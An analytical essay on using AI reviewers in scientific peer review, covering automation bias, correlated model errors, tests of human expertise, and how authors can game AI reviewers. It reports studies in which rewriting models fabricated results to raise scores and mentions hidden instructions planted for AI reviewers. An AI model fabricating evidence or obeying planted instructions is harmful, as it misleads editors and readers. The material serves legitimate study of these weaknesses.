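The four supervisors' ratings are much closer together than the original reviewers' ratings. Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring, the tendency to stay near the first piece of information one receives. All four had read the same long list of strengths and weaknesses, which may have nudged them towards the borderline. The critique may also have been fair and helped them avoid the misreadings that made the original reviewers disagree. We can't tell which explanation is right from one paper with no correct score. Four randomly chosen people might also agree this closely by chance, and the original reviewers' scores came after the authors had replied to them, while the supervisors'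 scores did not follow a reply.

Anchoring could make the time saving that Wang and colleagues hope for less worthwhile. They compare four full human reviews with two full reviews plus two people supervising one AI critique. If supervising takes half as long as reviewing, the second arrangement takes as much time as three full reviews, and both yield four judgments. But two people who judge a paper from the same critique will share its errors and omissions, so a chair who counts their opinions as independent is overestimating her evidence.

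### Experts who give up a right answer

People who want to check can still defer too much. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. An editor makes an error of commission by accepting a false alarm in an AI review, and an error of omission by overlooking a flaw because the review doesn't mention it.

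Most of the recent experiments on experts come from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies et al., 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

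In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (64.6%), which Chanda and colleagues regard as discriminating judgment rather than blind deference. But the result depended heavily on whether physicians thought the sources supported the AI's wrong answer. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source did support it.

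The numbers are small, and a physician who was already wavering may have read the source more generously, so the citation may not have caused the change of mind. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who hopes to make AI reviews easy to check by having the AI quote the paper for every criticism. A quotation lets an editor find the passage in seconds, but it can also persuade her that the criticism is right when the passage doesn't support it.

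In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved their performance overall. Wrong advice overturned correct estimates at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% that an older review found across medical specialties. The experts made half their estimates under time pressure, which didn't make these reversals more frequent but did make the resulting errors larger, because the experts relied on the AI more. More experienced experts relied on it less. The AI's estimate influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, which makes anchoring a plausible explanation for the four supervisors' similar ratings.

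Experience doesn't always offer much protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had invented. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. No real product would be introduced in quite this way, but an AI reviewer with a good record also gives its users a run of correct answers before its first serious mistake.

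The effort of checking also matters, as the model predicts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 non-experts were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If so, editors will defer most to the AI on the specialist criticisms they are least able to judge.

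Some reviewers do check. *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026) cites a study in which reviewers who used ChatGPT found it easier to summarize papers and phrase their judgments, but saved no time overall because of the effort of verifying what it wrote.

The medical experiments probably understate the difficulty for an editor. The physicians in the dermatology study reached their own answers before they saw the AI's, and *Trusting the Tool* lists this order of work among the things that reduce over-reliance. An editor who reads an AI review of a paper she hasn't read has not formed her own opinion first. The experiments also measured errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, but missed flaws are the harder problem for an editor.

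### Checks passed on to the next reader

When one person skips a check, someone else may have to do it. In *Managing Verification Debt*, Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) define verification debt as the accumulated validation work that people still have to do before they can rely on a claim, method or result. A claim can carry this debt and still be true. The debt arises when someone builds on an unchecked claim, for example by using it to design an experiment or reach a decision, and not merely when someone postpones a check. With each further step, an error does more harm and its source becomes harder to trace.

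When authors submit a paper with unchecked AI work in it, the checking falls to the referees, who have less time and know less about how the work was done. Suppose a model wrote the analysis for the tutoring study and dropped the pupils who quit, and the authors didn't notice. The referee has an AI reviewer assess the paper, and it misses the omission too. The area chair bases her decision on that review, and later researchers cite the result because it passed peer review. Everyone in this chain assumed that someone before them had checked the work. Celik and Al-Hashimi warn that when AI reviews assess AI-generated claims without enough expert scrutiny, claims begin to gain acceptance by circulating instead of by being verified.

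The model of checking shows how the assumption can let errors through. Suppose an AI reviewer is right 90% of the time, and the referee and the area chair both have the same costs and abilities as the worker in the example. If the area chair thinks the referee checked the review as fully as he could, she expects it to be right 95% of the time, which is above the point where she stops checking. But if he didn't check at all, the review is still right only 90% of the time, and she would have checked it had she known.

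Celik and Al-Hashimi propose that researchers keep a structured record of a project's claims, assumptions, sources and tests. The record would show which items came from an AI, who checked each one and when. At certain points, which they call decision gates, the project could continue only after an accountable person had resolved the outstanding checks or explicitly accepted the risk of leaving them unresolved. A compact version of the record could accompany a submitted paper.

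Their paper is a commentary without data, and they acknowledge that a check recorded as done may have been superficial. But a simple record of checks would suit delegated reviews well. A referee could mark each criticism as "checked against the paper" or "not checked" before passing the review on. The area chair would then know where to focus, and the referee would have to lie outright to claim a check he hadn't made. The record would help much more with false alarms than with missed flaws, since a referee can't mark a criticism that the review doesn't contain.

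### What would make people check

The worked example allows a rough comparison of the incentives a venue could offer. Huang and colleagues propose a bonus for success and a reward for observable checking. The other rows come from changing one value in their formula.

| Change to the example | Worker stops checking once the AI is right more than |
|---|---|
| None | 93.75% |
| Bonus of 1 when the task succeeds | 94.3% |
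| Reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort | 95% |
| Loss from failure doubles, from 6 to 12 | 96% |
| A full check costs 10% of doing the work, instead of 40% | 98.4% |
| Only half of all failures ever come to light | 81.8% |

The reward of 0.2 offsets a fifth of the effort of checking and barely changes the threshold. Reducing that effort changes it the most, so tools that speed up checking also make it more likely that anyone will check. The size of each effect depends on the chosen values, and some changes are harder to make than others. Evidence that is quick to read may also persuade people more than it should. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task, but can increase it otherwise.

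The last row matters most for peer review. Huang and colleagues assume that the worker bears the consequences of every failure, but a referee rarely does, because a flaw he misses may never come to light. If only half of the failures come to light, he has half as much at stake. In the example, if fewer than about 24% do, he never checks, however bad the AI is, because redoing the work takes more effort than correcting an error is worth to him.

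This limits what a venue can achieve by making a named person responsible, as ICLR does. ICML warns reviewers and area chairs that it may reject all their papers if they fail in their duties. That penalty is severe, and the *International AI Safety Report* lists accountability among the factors that affect how strongly people defer to automation. But ICML's mass rejections punished reviewers for using a model, which the organizers could prove. A reviewer who carefully verified the model's text would have received the same penalty as one who never read it. Punishing missed flaws would be unfair, since honest referees miss most of them too. It would also encourage referees to repeat every criticism the AI makes, including false alarms.

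A venue could catch lapses more often by mixing reviews it knows are wrong in with the real ones. In the example, if the AI is right 97% of the time, the worker doesn't check. If about one review in 30 is a planted fake, and missing a fake is as bad for him as missing a real error, the share of wrong reviews rises back to one in sixteen, and any more fakes make checking worthwhile for him again. This argument assumes a rational checker, and tired area chairs may respond differently.

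To test for false alarms, the venue would add a criticism to a review that the paper plainly refutes. To test for missed flaws, it would delete the most serious criticism from a good review and see whether the area chair notices the flaw unprompted. ICML's 1,728 area chairs handled about 14 papers each. With one planted review per chair, the conference could estimate the share of such reviews its chairs catch to within two or three percentage points, though it would learn very little about any individual chair. The organizers would have to withdraw each fake before it affected a decision, and the test would take up the time of mostly unpaid people. If the fakes were crude, chairs would also learn to recognize only crude ones.

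Hiring auditors to do the venue's spot checks would avoid some of these problems, because payment makes up for the effort that discourages the worker in the model. But an auditor can also hand the job to an AI and collect the fee. The venue would find his report as hard to judge as any other review, so it would have to test him with planted errors. It should also avoid paying him for each flaw he reports, because that would reward false alarms.

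Auditing a small sample deters careless referees only if the penalties are drastic. If a conference audits 200 of its 10,000 reviews, a referee who submits a review without checking it has at most a 2% chance of being caught. He would need 50 times as much at stake to care as much as the worker who is penalized for every failure. A penalty that large is hard to justify for overlooking a flaw, but easier to justify for a false statement. For example, a referee might say he read the appendix and checked the criticism about the number of tests, when the appendix reports the correction.

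## Do human reviewers add anything a more accurate AI lacks?

Having people check AI reviews is worthwhile only if they can improve on the AI's decisions. A referee who is less accurate than the AI can still do that if he knows something about the paper that the AI review doesn't contain. Suppose an AI reviewer and a human referee each judge the same ten papers, five sound and five seriously flawed. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

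| | Papers 1–4 | Paper 5 | Paper 6 | Papers 7–8 | Papers 9–10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | sound | sound | flawed | flawed | flawed | |
| AI | pass | pass | reject | reject | **pass** | 8 |
| Human | pass | **reject** | reject | **pass** | reject | 7 |
| Reject if the AI or the human objects | pass | **reject** | reject | reject | reject | 9 |
| Reject if either of two copies of the AI objects | pass | pass | reject | reject | **pass** | 8 |

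The referee makes more mistakes than the AI, but he objects to both flawed papers that it passes, papers 9 and 10. An editor who rejects every paper that either of them objects to gets nine verdicts right. A second copy of the AI passes the same two papers, so consulting it changes nothing. If the referee had instead been wrong about papers 5, 9 and 10, he would still have scored seven, but the editor using the same rule would have got only seven right, fewer than the AI gets alone.

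Under the log-odds rule, the editor would have ignored this referee, because with two judges the rule always follows the more accurate one. The rule treats a judge's rejections and passes as equally reliable. Here the AI's three rejections are all correct, but two of its seven passes are mistakes, so the editor should listen to the referee when the AI passes a paper. She can learn this only from papers whose true verdicts she knows. Whether real referees are as useful as this one depends on how much their knowledge and mistakes differ from the AI's.

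### How often two reviewers make the same point

In their study of *Nature*-family papers, Kim and colleagues compared criticisms that different reviewers made of the same paper. They counted two criticisms as overlapping if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. For example, a complaint that a graph lacks error bars doesn't overlap with a complaint about the same graph's colours. Because there were 65,704 pairs to compare, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify them. It matched human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and they corrected the results for its error rate.

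Criticisms by two different AI reviewers overlapped in 20.9% of pairs, compared with 3.4% for two human referees and 5.1% for an AI and a human. The AI reviewers overlapped this much even though all three ran on models from different companies. The limit of five criticisms probably explains part of the difference, because reviewers who can name only the most serious problems are more likely to name the same ones. The AI reviewers' identical instructions may also have contributed.

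An editor who replaced a whole human panel with these three AI reviewers would lose many criticisms. For 83.0% of the human criticisms, at least one AI reviewer criticized the same part of the paper, but at least one made the same point for only 46.3%. Among the human criticisms that experts rated highest, at least one AI reviewer made the same point for 59.2%.

These figures also depend on how many criticisms the AI was allowed to make. Three AI reviews together contained about 13 criticisms, compared with about 25 in three human reviews, so the AI panel could hardly have covered everything. When Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.4 make up to fifteen criticisms per paper, it raised 42.3% of the good human criticisms, up from 26.6%.

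The AI reviewers also raised points that no human did. These made up 26.0% of their criticisms, and the scientists judged 81.8% of them correct, about the same share as for the rest. Some came from reading the authors' code, which one scientist called impressive and reported having no time to do regularly. On average, an AI reviewer repeated 27.1% of a human referee's criticisms, and another human repeated 25.8%, so replacing one referee with an AI reduces a panel's variety only a little.

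The scientists' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments about weaknesses, was that an AI reviewer didn't know what is normal in the field. One AI reviewer, for example, faulted the particle physics paper for keeping material inside CERN. A referee who knows the field can tell an editor to ignore such a criticism, even if he has found no new problems.

### The hivemind

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* calls the excessive agreement among AI reviewers a "hivemind effect". It first examines all 75,800 reviews of the 19,490 papers under review at ICLR 2026, which Pangram's software had sorted by degree of AI involvement. The researchers converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its wording and meaning, then measured how close the lists were, with identical reviews scoring 1. Reviews of different papers were only slightly more similar if they were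 fully AI-generated, averaging 0.486 compared with 0.467 for the rest.

The gap was larger in a simulation that compared ICLR's human reviews of 60 randomly chosen papers with those of AI reviewers based on GPT-5.1 and Claude.

| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Similarity of reviews of different papers | 0.470 | 0.646 (GPT-5.1), 0.553 (Claude) |

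The AI reviewers often asked questions that would fit almost any paper. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for under 1%. A shared style raises these similarity scores even if the content differs. But the difference between human and AI reviews of the same paper was larger when the researchers compared only the sections on weaknesses and questions, so stock summaries can't explain the difference.

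The AI reviewers' scores also correlated more with one another (0.49) than with human scores (0.15). Among 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI review, an accepted paper had a higher average human score than a rejected one 82% of the time and a higher average AI score 71% of the time, counting ties as half. This is weak evidence that the humans were better judges, because the area chairs read the human scores before deciding and may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written.

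Similar reviews are a problem only when they share mistakes, since two perfect reviewers would also find the same flaws. Neither study measured how common shared mistakes are.

### Would a mixture of models do instead?

An editor who wants varied opinions could run several models, or one model with several prompts, for far less than a human reviewer costs. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ judges carry about as much statistical information as

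$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Copies of the same model that always err together have $\rho = 1$, so any number of them count as one judge.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on fewer than one. A majority vote of the nine beat the best single model by 0.2 percentage points on one set of questions and lost to it on two others.

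Kohli's figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours humans, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 annotators. Any mistake that most of them made became the correct answer, so the figures largely leave out the errors that humans share.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three companies, were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. Varying the prompt also did little to make errors more independent. In a panel of five small models that each judged with two styles of prompt, errors were as strongly correlated between the styles as within them. Retraining a model from a different random starting point added the equivalent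 of about a tenth of an independent judge.

Hossain and colleagues increased the panel's variety by adding five small, weaker models to six leading ones, which raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. An editor who adds weaker judges for variety can therefore get worse decisions if she gives them equal votes.

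Both studies used short questions with a few possible answers, but a reviewer of a paper can be right or wrong in many more ways. The astrophysics tests of Zubeldia and colleagues are more encouraging for mixtures of reviewers, because Skepthical and Claude Code missed numerical and citation errors almost independently. Those two systems work differently, so giving AI reviewers different methods may add more variety than using reviewers from different companies. Nobody seems to have tested this on the flaws that matter most, such as the one in the tutoring study.

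It is also unclear why models share errors. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) blame training that rewards answers people prefer, which they say pushes models towards consensus. In their experiment, 12 models from four companies proposed similar scientific hypotheses. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with one such method, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15.

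Some knowledge may be missing from every model because nobody wrote it down. In research on solid battery materials, for example, Bisht and colleagues write that experienced researchers know which published recipes need undocumented adjustments and which measurements reflect the shape of the sample instead of the material. A referee with that experience could spot a problem that no choice of models or prompts would reveal. The referee might lose this advantage if someone recorded that knowledge. Bisht and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts to make certain compounds chose better conditions for making new ones than experienced chemists did.

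### A test for what humans know

A journal can test whether its referees know something an AI reviewer doesn't. Alur, Laine and colleagues devised such a test in *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) and tried it on emergency-room physicians' decisions about whether to hospitalize 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, estimates a patient's risk from nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure.

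The formula was more accurate than the physicians. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the physicians' decisions. The physicians were less accurate partly because they were cautious. They admitted 99% of the patients who turned out to need care, while the formula with that threshold would have admitted 73%.

The test ignores overall accuracy and asks whether the physicians' decisions still predict what happened to patients whom the formula can't tell apart:

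1. Find pairs of patients with the same nine facts, or nearly the same.
2. Count the mistakes in the physicians' actual decisions about these patients.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the two decisions, then count the mistakes again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times, and see how often the swapped decisions do as well as the real ones.

If the physicians knew only the nine facts, swapping their decisions between two patients with identical facts would do no harm on average. But among 500 such pairs, 21 swaps would have added mistakes and only 2 would have removed any. The rest would have made no difference, because the two patients had the same decision or the same outcome. A result this lopsided would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The physicians were evidently using information that isn't in the formula. For example, they could ask whether a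 patient was taking blood thinners.

An AI reviewer reads the whole paper, and no two papers are identical. But Alur and colleagues point out that the test can also match cases on an algorithm's own prediction, so a journal could pair papers to which the AI gave the same score. In the ten-paper example, the AI passes both paper 1, which is sound, and paper 9, which is flawed. The referee tells them apart, and swapping his verdicts would add two mistakes. To run the test, a journal would need three things for each paper:

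- A score from the AI reviewer, using one fixed model and set of instructions.
- A referee's verdict, reached before he saw the AI review. Otherwise he might only be repeating points from the review that the score doesn't reflect.
- An independent finding on whether the submitted manuscript had a serious flaw, including for rejected papers.

The last item is the hardest to get. Alur and colleagues warn that their test doesn't allow for decisions that influence the outcome, so citations and retractions are unsuitable because acceptance affects both. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are meant to change how their students do. A journal can avoid this problem by asking only what was wrong with the manuscript as submitted, since no later decision can change that.

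Experts would have to audit the papers to establish this. In the emergency room, 250 pairs were enough for a clear result. A journal that needed as many pairs would have to audit 500 papers, which would take 2,500 hours at five hours each. Planting errors would take less time, but would only show whether referees notice the kinds of errors that were planted. The auditors may also miss the same things the referees miss, which would make the referees look better informed than they are.

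A clear result would show that the referees know something the AI's score leaves out. A better AI might still find the same thing in the manuscript, and the knowledge might not be worth what the referees cost.

### Why combining humans and AI often backfires

Teams of humans and AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone, though they should do better than either if experts know things that algorithms don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers, of which 171 also measured the AI alone. The table shows how the teams compared, in standard deviations.

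| Team compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of human and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Part of the shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because the team is compared with whichever of the two did better in each experiment, and that one was probably a little lucky. The newer analysis has a further weakness: AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

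In the 2024 analysis, how well teams did depended heavily on whether the human or the AI was better alone. Teams beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations when the human was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same procedure and equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 69%. In identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment.

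This is compatible with the emergency-room result because the two kinds of study measure different things. Alur and colleagues tested whether human decisions contain extra information. The experiments show what happens when people see an AI's answer and decide how to use it. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final decision. A person can know something useful and still overrule the AI in the wrong cases. In the ten-paper example, an editor who sides with the referee whenever he disagrees with the AI gets seven papers right. She gets nine right if she sides with him only when the AI passes a paper, so the first rule wastes much of what the referee knows.

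Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, turn this idea into a general method. They sort cases into groups that the available algorithms can't usefully divide any further, and measure how well the human's verdict predicts the outcome within each group. For group $k$, the estimated probability that a paper is flawed would be

$$\gamma_k + \beta_k h,$$

where $h$ is 1 if the referee objects and 0 if he doesn't. The weight $\beta_k$ is the flaw rate among papers he objects to, minus the rate among papers he passes. Among the seven papers that the AI passes in the example, two of the three he objects to are flawed and none of the other four are, so the weight is 67 percentage points. All three papers that the AI rejects are flawed whatever he thinks of them, so there his weight is zero. The method can also use written comments instead of a verdict.

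Alur and colleagues tested whether radiologists add anything to algorithms, using 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and several radiologists had examined for a collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the algorithms. But on the 29.6% of X-rays where all eight algorithms reported a collapsed lung, the radiologists could still partly tell which patients had one. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group without a collapsed lung, while identifying 84.0% of those with one. The radiologists had only the X-rays to go on, so they must have read something in them differently from the algorithms. However, the answer key was the majority view of five other radiologists, which may have favoured human readings.

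For a journal, this is a reason not to show the referee the AI's verdict and let him overrule it. The journal could instead ask for his objections first and have the editor check those that concern papers the AI would pass. A 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some support for dividing the work in advance. Teams whose members handled different parts of a task did better than other teams, though the experiments may also have differed in other ways. Whenever the journal changed its AI reviewer, it would have to measure again where its referees help, because a new model may miss flaws in different papers.

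## Does a tested AI reviewer stay reliable once authors write for it?

A journal may have to retest an AI reviewer even if it keeps the same one, because authors can tailor their papers to it. An author who knows or guesses which model a venue uses can run a draft through it, revise, and repeat until the review is favourable, which nobody can do with a human referee. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) applies Goodhart's law to this situation: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

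Many such revisions make a paper better. Suppose an AI reviewer points out that the tutoring study's average leaves out the pupils who quit. The authors can put those pupils back and report a smaller gain, or they can keep the average and add a confident paragraph on why pupils who finished the programme are the right group to study. If the reviewer would accept either revision, the second is much more attractive because it keeps the larger gain. A test the venue ran before authors wrote such paragraphs would then overstate how well the reviewer guards against the flaw.

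Authors revise in response to AI feedback. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 31,020 preprints in which tailored AI feedback raised the rate of revision within a month by about an eighth. A few authors have also hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their manuscripts, which most conferences forbid. We have much less evidence about what authors do when they know an AI will help assess their papers, so most of the research uses experiments in which a language model plays the author.

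### The price of testing again

A test result also stops applying when the venue replaces the model, which happens often. The two OpenAI models in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, have version dates less than four months apart. Results for one model are weak evidence about the next. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had five models score versions of the same 120 papers, and the average score ranged from 5.0 with Claude Sonnet 5 to 7.7 with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A venue that used scores to choose which papers go to human referees would have to reset its threshold with every new model. It could keep an old model to preserve the test result, but authors would then have longer to learn what raises its scores.

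Either way, the venue has to repeat the test. A spot check of 60 reviews for missed flaws takes about 300 hours, or 0.9 minutes per review when spread over 20,000 reviews. Repeating it every two months for a year takes six times as long, or 5.4 minutes per review, which is still under 2% of the five hours that a fresh review takes. A journal with 1,000 reviews a year has to spread the same work over far fewer reviews. The table gives the testing time in minutes per review, and the last column assumes that the venue rotates between three AI reviewers and tests each separately.

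| Venue | One test | Six tests a year | Six tests of each of three AI reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 reviews a year | 0.9 | 5.4 | 16.2 |
| 1,000 reviews a year | 18 | 108 | 324 |

A conference that produces all its reviews within a few weeks may need only one test a year. A journal that receives papers all year has to repeat the test, and six tests take about a third of the time it would need to review everything from scratch.

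Planted-error tests are cheaper to repeat. Zubeldia and colleagues' test cost $930 in model fees, so running it six times would add about 28 cents per review at the larger venue. But unlike a planted-error test on older papers, a spot check of current submissions measures the effect of authors tuning their papers for the AI reviewer, because those submissions include any tuned papers the venue has received.

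### Rewriting papers for a higher score

Baumann and colleagues tested how easily a rewrite can raise an AI reviewer's score. An AI reviewer assessed 60 randomly chosen ICLR 2026 papers. A language model then rewrote each paper in a single pass, with its review as input, and the AI reviewer scored the new version. They call this "paper laundering", meaning cosmetic rewriting that raises AI scores without improving the science. They used four prompts, two rewriting models (GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4) and three reviewers (the same two models and Claude Sonnet 4.5), for a total of 24 combinations.

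Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, a statistically significant increase in nearly every combination. Each rewrite cost about 25 cents. Scores from the GPT reviewers tended to rise more than Claude's, which fits other evidence that models favour text from their own family. The researchers did not pick papers for their low scores, so random variation between two reviews of the same paper can't explain the average increase.

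It is less clear that style alone produced the gain. Baumann and colleagues compared the wording of the two versions and found that the rewriting models had added 78% more hedging words (such as "may") than they removed, and 45% more emphasis words (such as "robust"). They also read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of invented accuracy figures and another a new theorem without a proof. Hatzel and colleagues object that the prompts did not limit the models to cosmetic edits and may have encouraged deeper ones. This is a fair objection to the claim about style, but rewarding invented results is an even worse fault in an AI reviewer than rewarding polished prose.

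Hatzel and colleagues ran their own version on 984 papers, mostly in computational linguistics, with the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B as both reviewer and editor. The editor revised each paper for ten rounds, and its permitted changes ranged from cosmetic edits only to fabricated results. The method worked in some settings, and overall scores rose for 36% of the papers.

Li and colleagues separated style from substance more carefully. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite 120 ICLR 2026 papers in opposite directions in each of six respects, such as claiming novelty more assertively or more cautiously. The models had to preserve the methods and findings, and a program checked that citations, figures and code stayed the same, though the rewriting could still change a sentence's exact meaning. AI reviewers gave a score of 6 or more, the level of a weak acceptance, 13 percentage points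 more often when a paper emphasized its favourable results than when it played them down. They did so 12 points more often when a paper claimed novelty assertively rather than cautiously, so an author may lose marks for being properly cautious.

This doesn't quite match the word counts from Baumann and colleagues, because their rewritten papers hedged more and scored higher. The counts show what the models changed, but not which changes raised the scores.

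Li and colleagues also made all six favourable changes at once. The table shows how average scores changed.

| AI reviewer | Rewritten by GPT-5.5 | Rewritten by Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | +0.06 | +0.23 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | +0.08 | +0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.12 | +0.47 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.01 | +0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.14 | +0.19 |
| Average | +0.02 | +0.29 |

Opus's rewrites raised every reviewer's average score, while GPT-5.5's made almost no difference overall. Telling the reviewers to demand evidence and not to reward presentation made them harsher, but the rewrites influenced them just as easily. With that prompt, Opus's rewrites still raised scores by an average of 0.46.

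These gains are modest, and feedback from an AI reviewer didn't increase them. Papers that a model rewrote, reviewed and rewrote again scored slightly lower on average than papers it rewrote twice without a review. Even when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting, reviewing and final scoring, the rewritten papers scored slightly lower than the originals.

Other researchers have used feedback to raise scores more. Wang, Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly rewrote papers in response to an AI reviewer while keeping the evidence fixed. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of ten, and some criticisms of limitations that hadn't changed became weaker or disappeared. Li and colleagues used only one round of feedback, which may explain part of the difference. Until someone explains the difference, a venue can't safely assume that the gains from tuning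 will stay small.

Scores can also rise because the papers have improved. *AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to an AI reviewer and can run code and design new experiments. A separate AI reviewer also scored the revised papers higher, which the developers regard as evidence of improvement. They may be right, since new experiments can make a paper better. But AI reviewers tend to agree with one another, so a second one can't establish whether a paper has improved or just suits AI reviewers.

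### Damage that leaves the score unchanged

A paper that scores higher after a rewrite may deserve some of the gain because it is clearer, but a score that stays the same when the paper gets worse is harder to excuse. Wang, Li and colleagues describe a test in which Dycke and Gurevych (2026) made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. In 391 versions, the edits broke a link between evidence and conclusion that the paper depended on. The other 540 had changes that did not affect soundness. The AI reviewers' scores, tone and choice of topics did not differ significantly between the damaged papers and those with superficial edits, though the reviewers did react to irrelevant changes of wording.

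This seems to conflict with the planted-error tests, in which the best AI reviewers find most of the errors. Newer models may explain some of the difference, but the tests also measure different things. A planted error counts as found if the review mentions it, while Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole. An AI reviewer could list the missing pupils as the fourth of five weaknesses in the tutoring study and still give the paper a 7. An editor who read the list could spot the fatal flaw, but a venue that sorted papers by score would miss it. So a good detection rate is not enough to justify using an AI reviewer's scores.

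An AI reviewer's score can also change when the science doesn't, and wording isn't the only cause. In *When AI reviews science*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two AI reviewers on papers submitted to ICLR 2025. The reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, penalized cautious writing and gave in to confident rebuttals that contained no evidence. The journal received the study in October 2025, so the models are probably out of date, but Li and colleagues found a similar penalty for caution in 2026. Even if a venue hides authors' names and institutions, the AI reviewer still sees how confidently they write, and letting them answer the review gives them another chance to persuade it without evidence.

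### Human referees and the same weaknesses

Human referees are also swayed by style and reputation, as defenders of AI review can point out. Experts even rate a padded review above the original. Wang, Li and colleagues also cite a study in which experts often preferred papers that a model had revised for presentation while keeping the core content fixed. Perhaps the revised papers were easier to understand, or perhaps their polish misled the experts as it does the models.

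Baumann and colleagues answer that human biases vary from one referee to the next and partly cancel out. Learning to please one referee teaches an author little about the others, whereas one rewriting method raised scores from several models. This is a good answer, although fashions within a field can also bias many referees the same way. Li and colleagues tested only AI reviewers, so their 2026 results don't show whether human referees would have reacted less to the same rewrites.

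### What could slow authors down

Some checks, such as running a program to see whether it reproduces a result, are hard to pass without doing the work. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which access to code, logs and records of each run raised the accuracy of audits from 55% to 82%. They also describe a 2026 test on 12 ICLR papers, in which language models had to answer reviews with new experiments as well as new text. The models' revisions were much worse than the authors' own final versions and sometimes included fabricated results. Current AI therefore seems much better at improving how a paper reads than at supplying missing work, and venues can take advantage of this by checking the work.

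Authors can still prepare their materials to pass such a check, for instance by depositing a data file that leaves out the pupils who quit the tutoring. Also, few papers come with code. In 2026, Yue and colleagues tested FactReview, their system that runs code, on existing papers rather than papers written to pass it.

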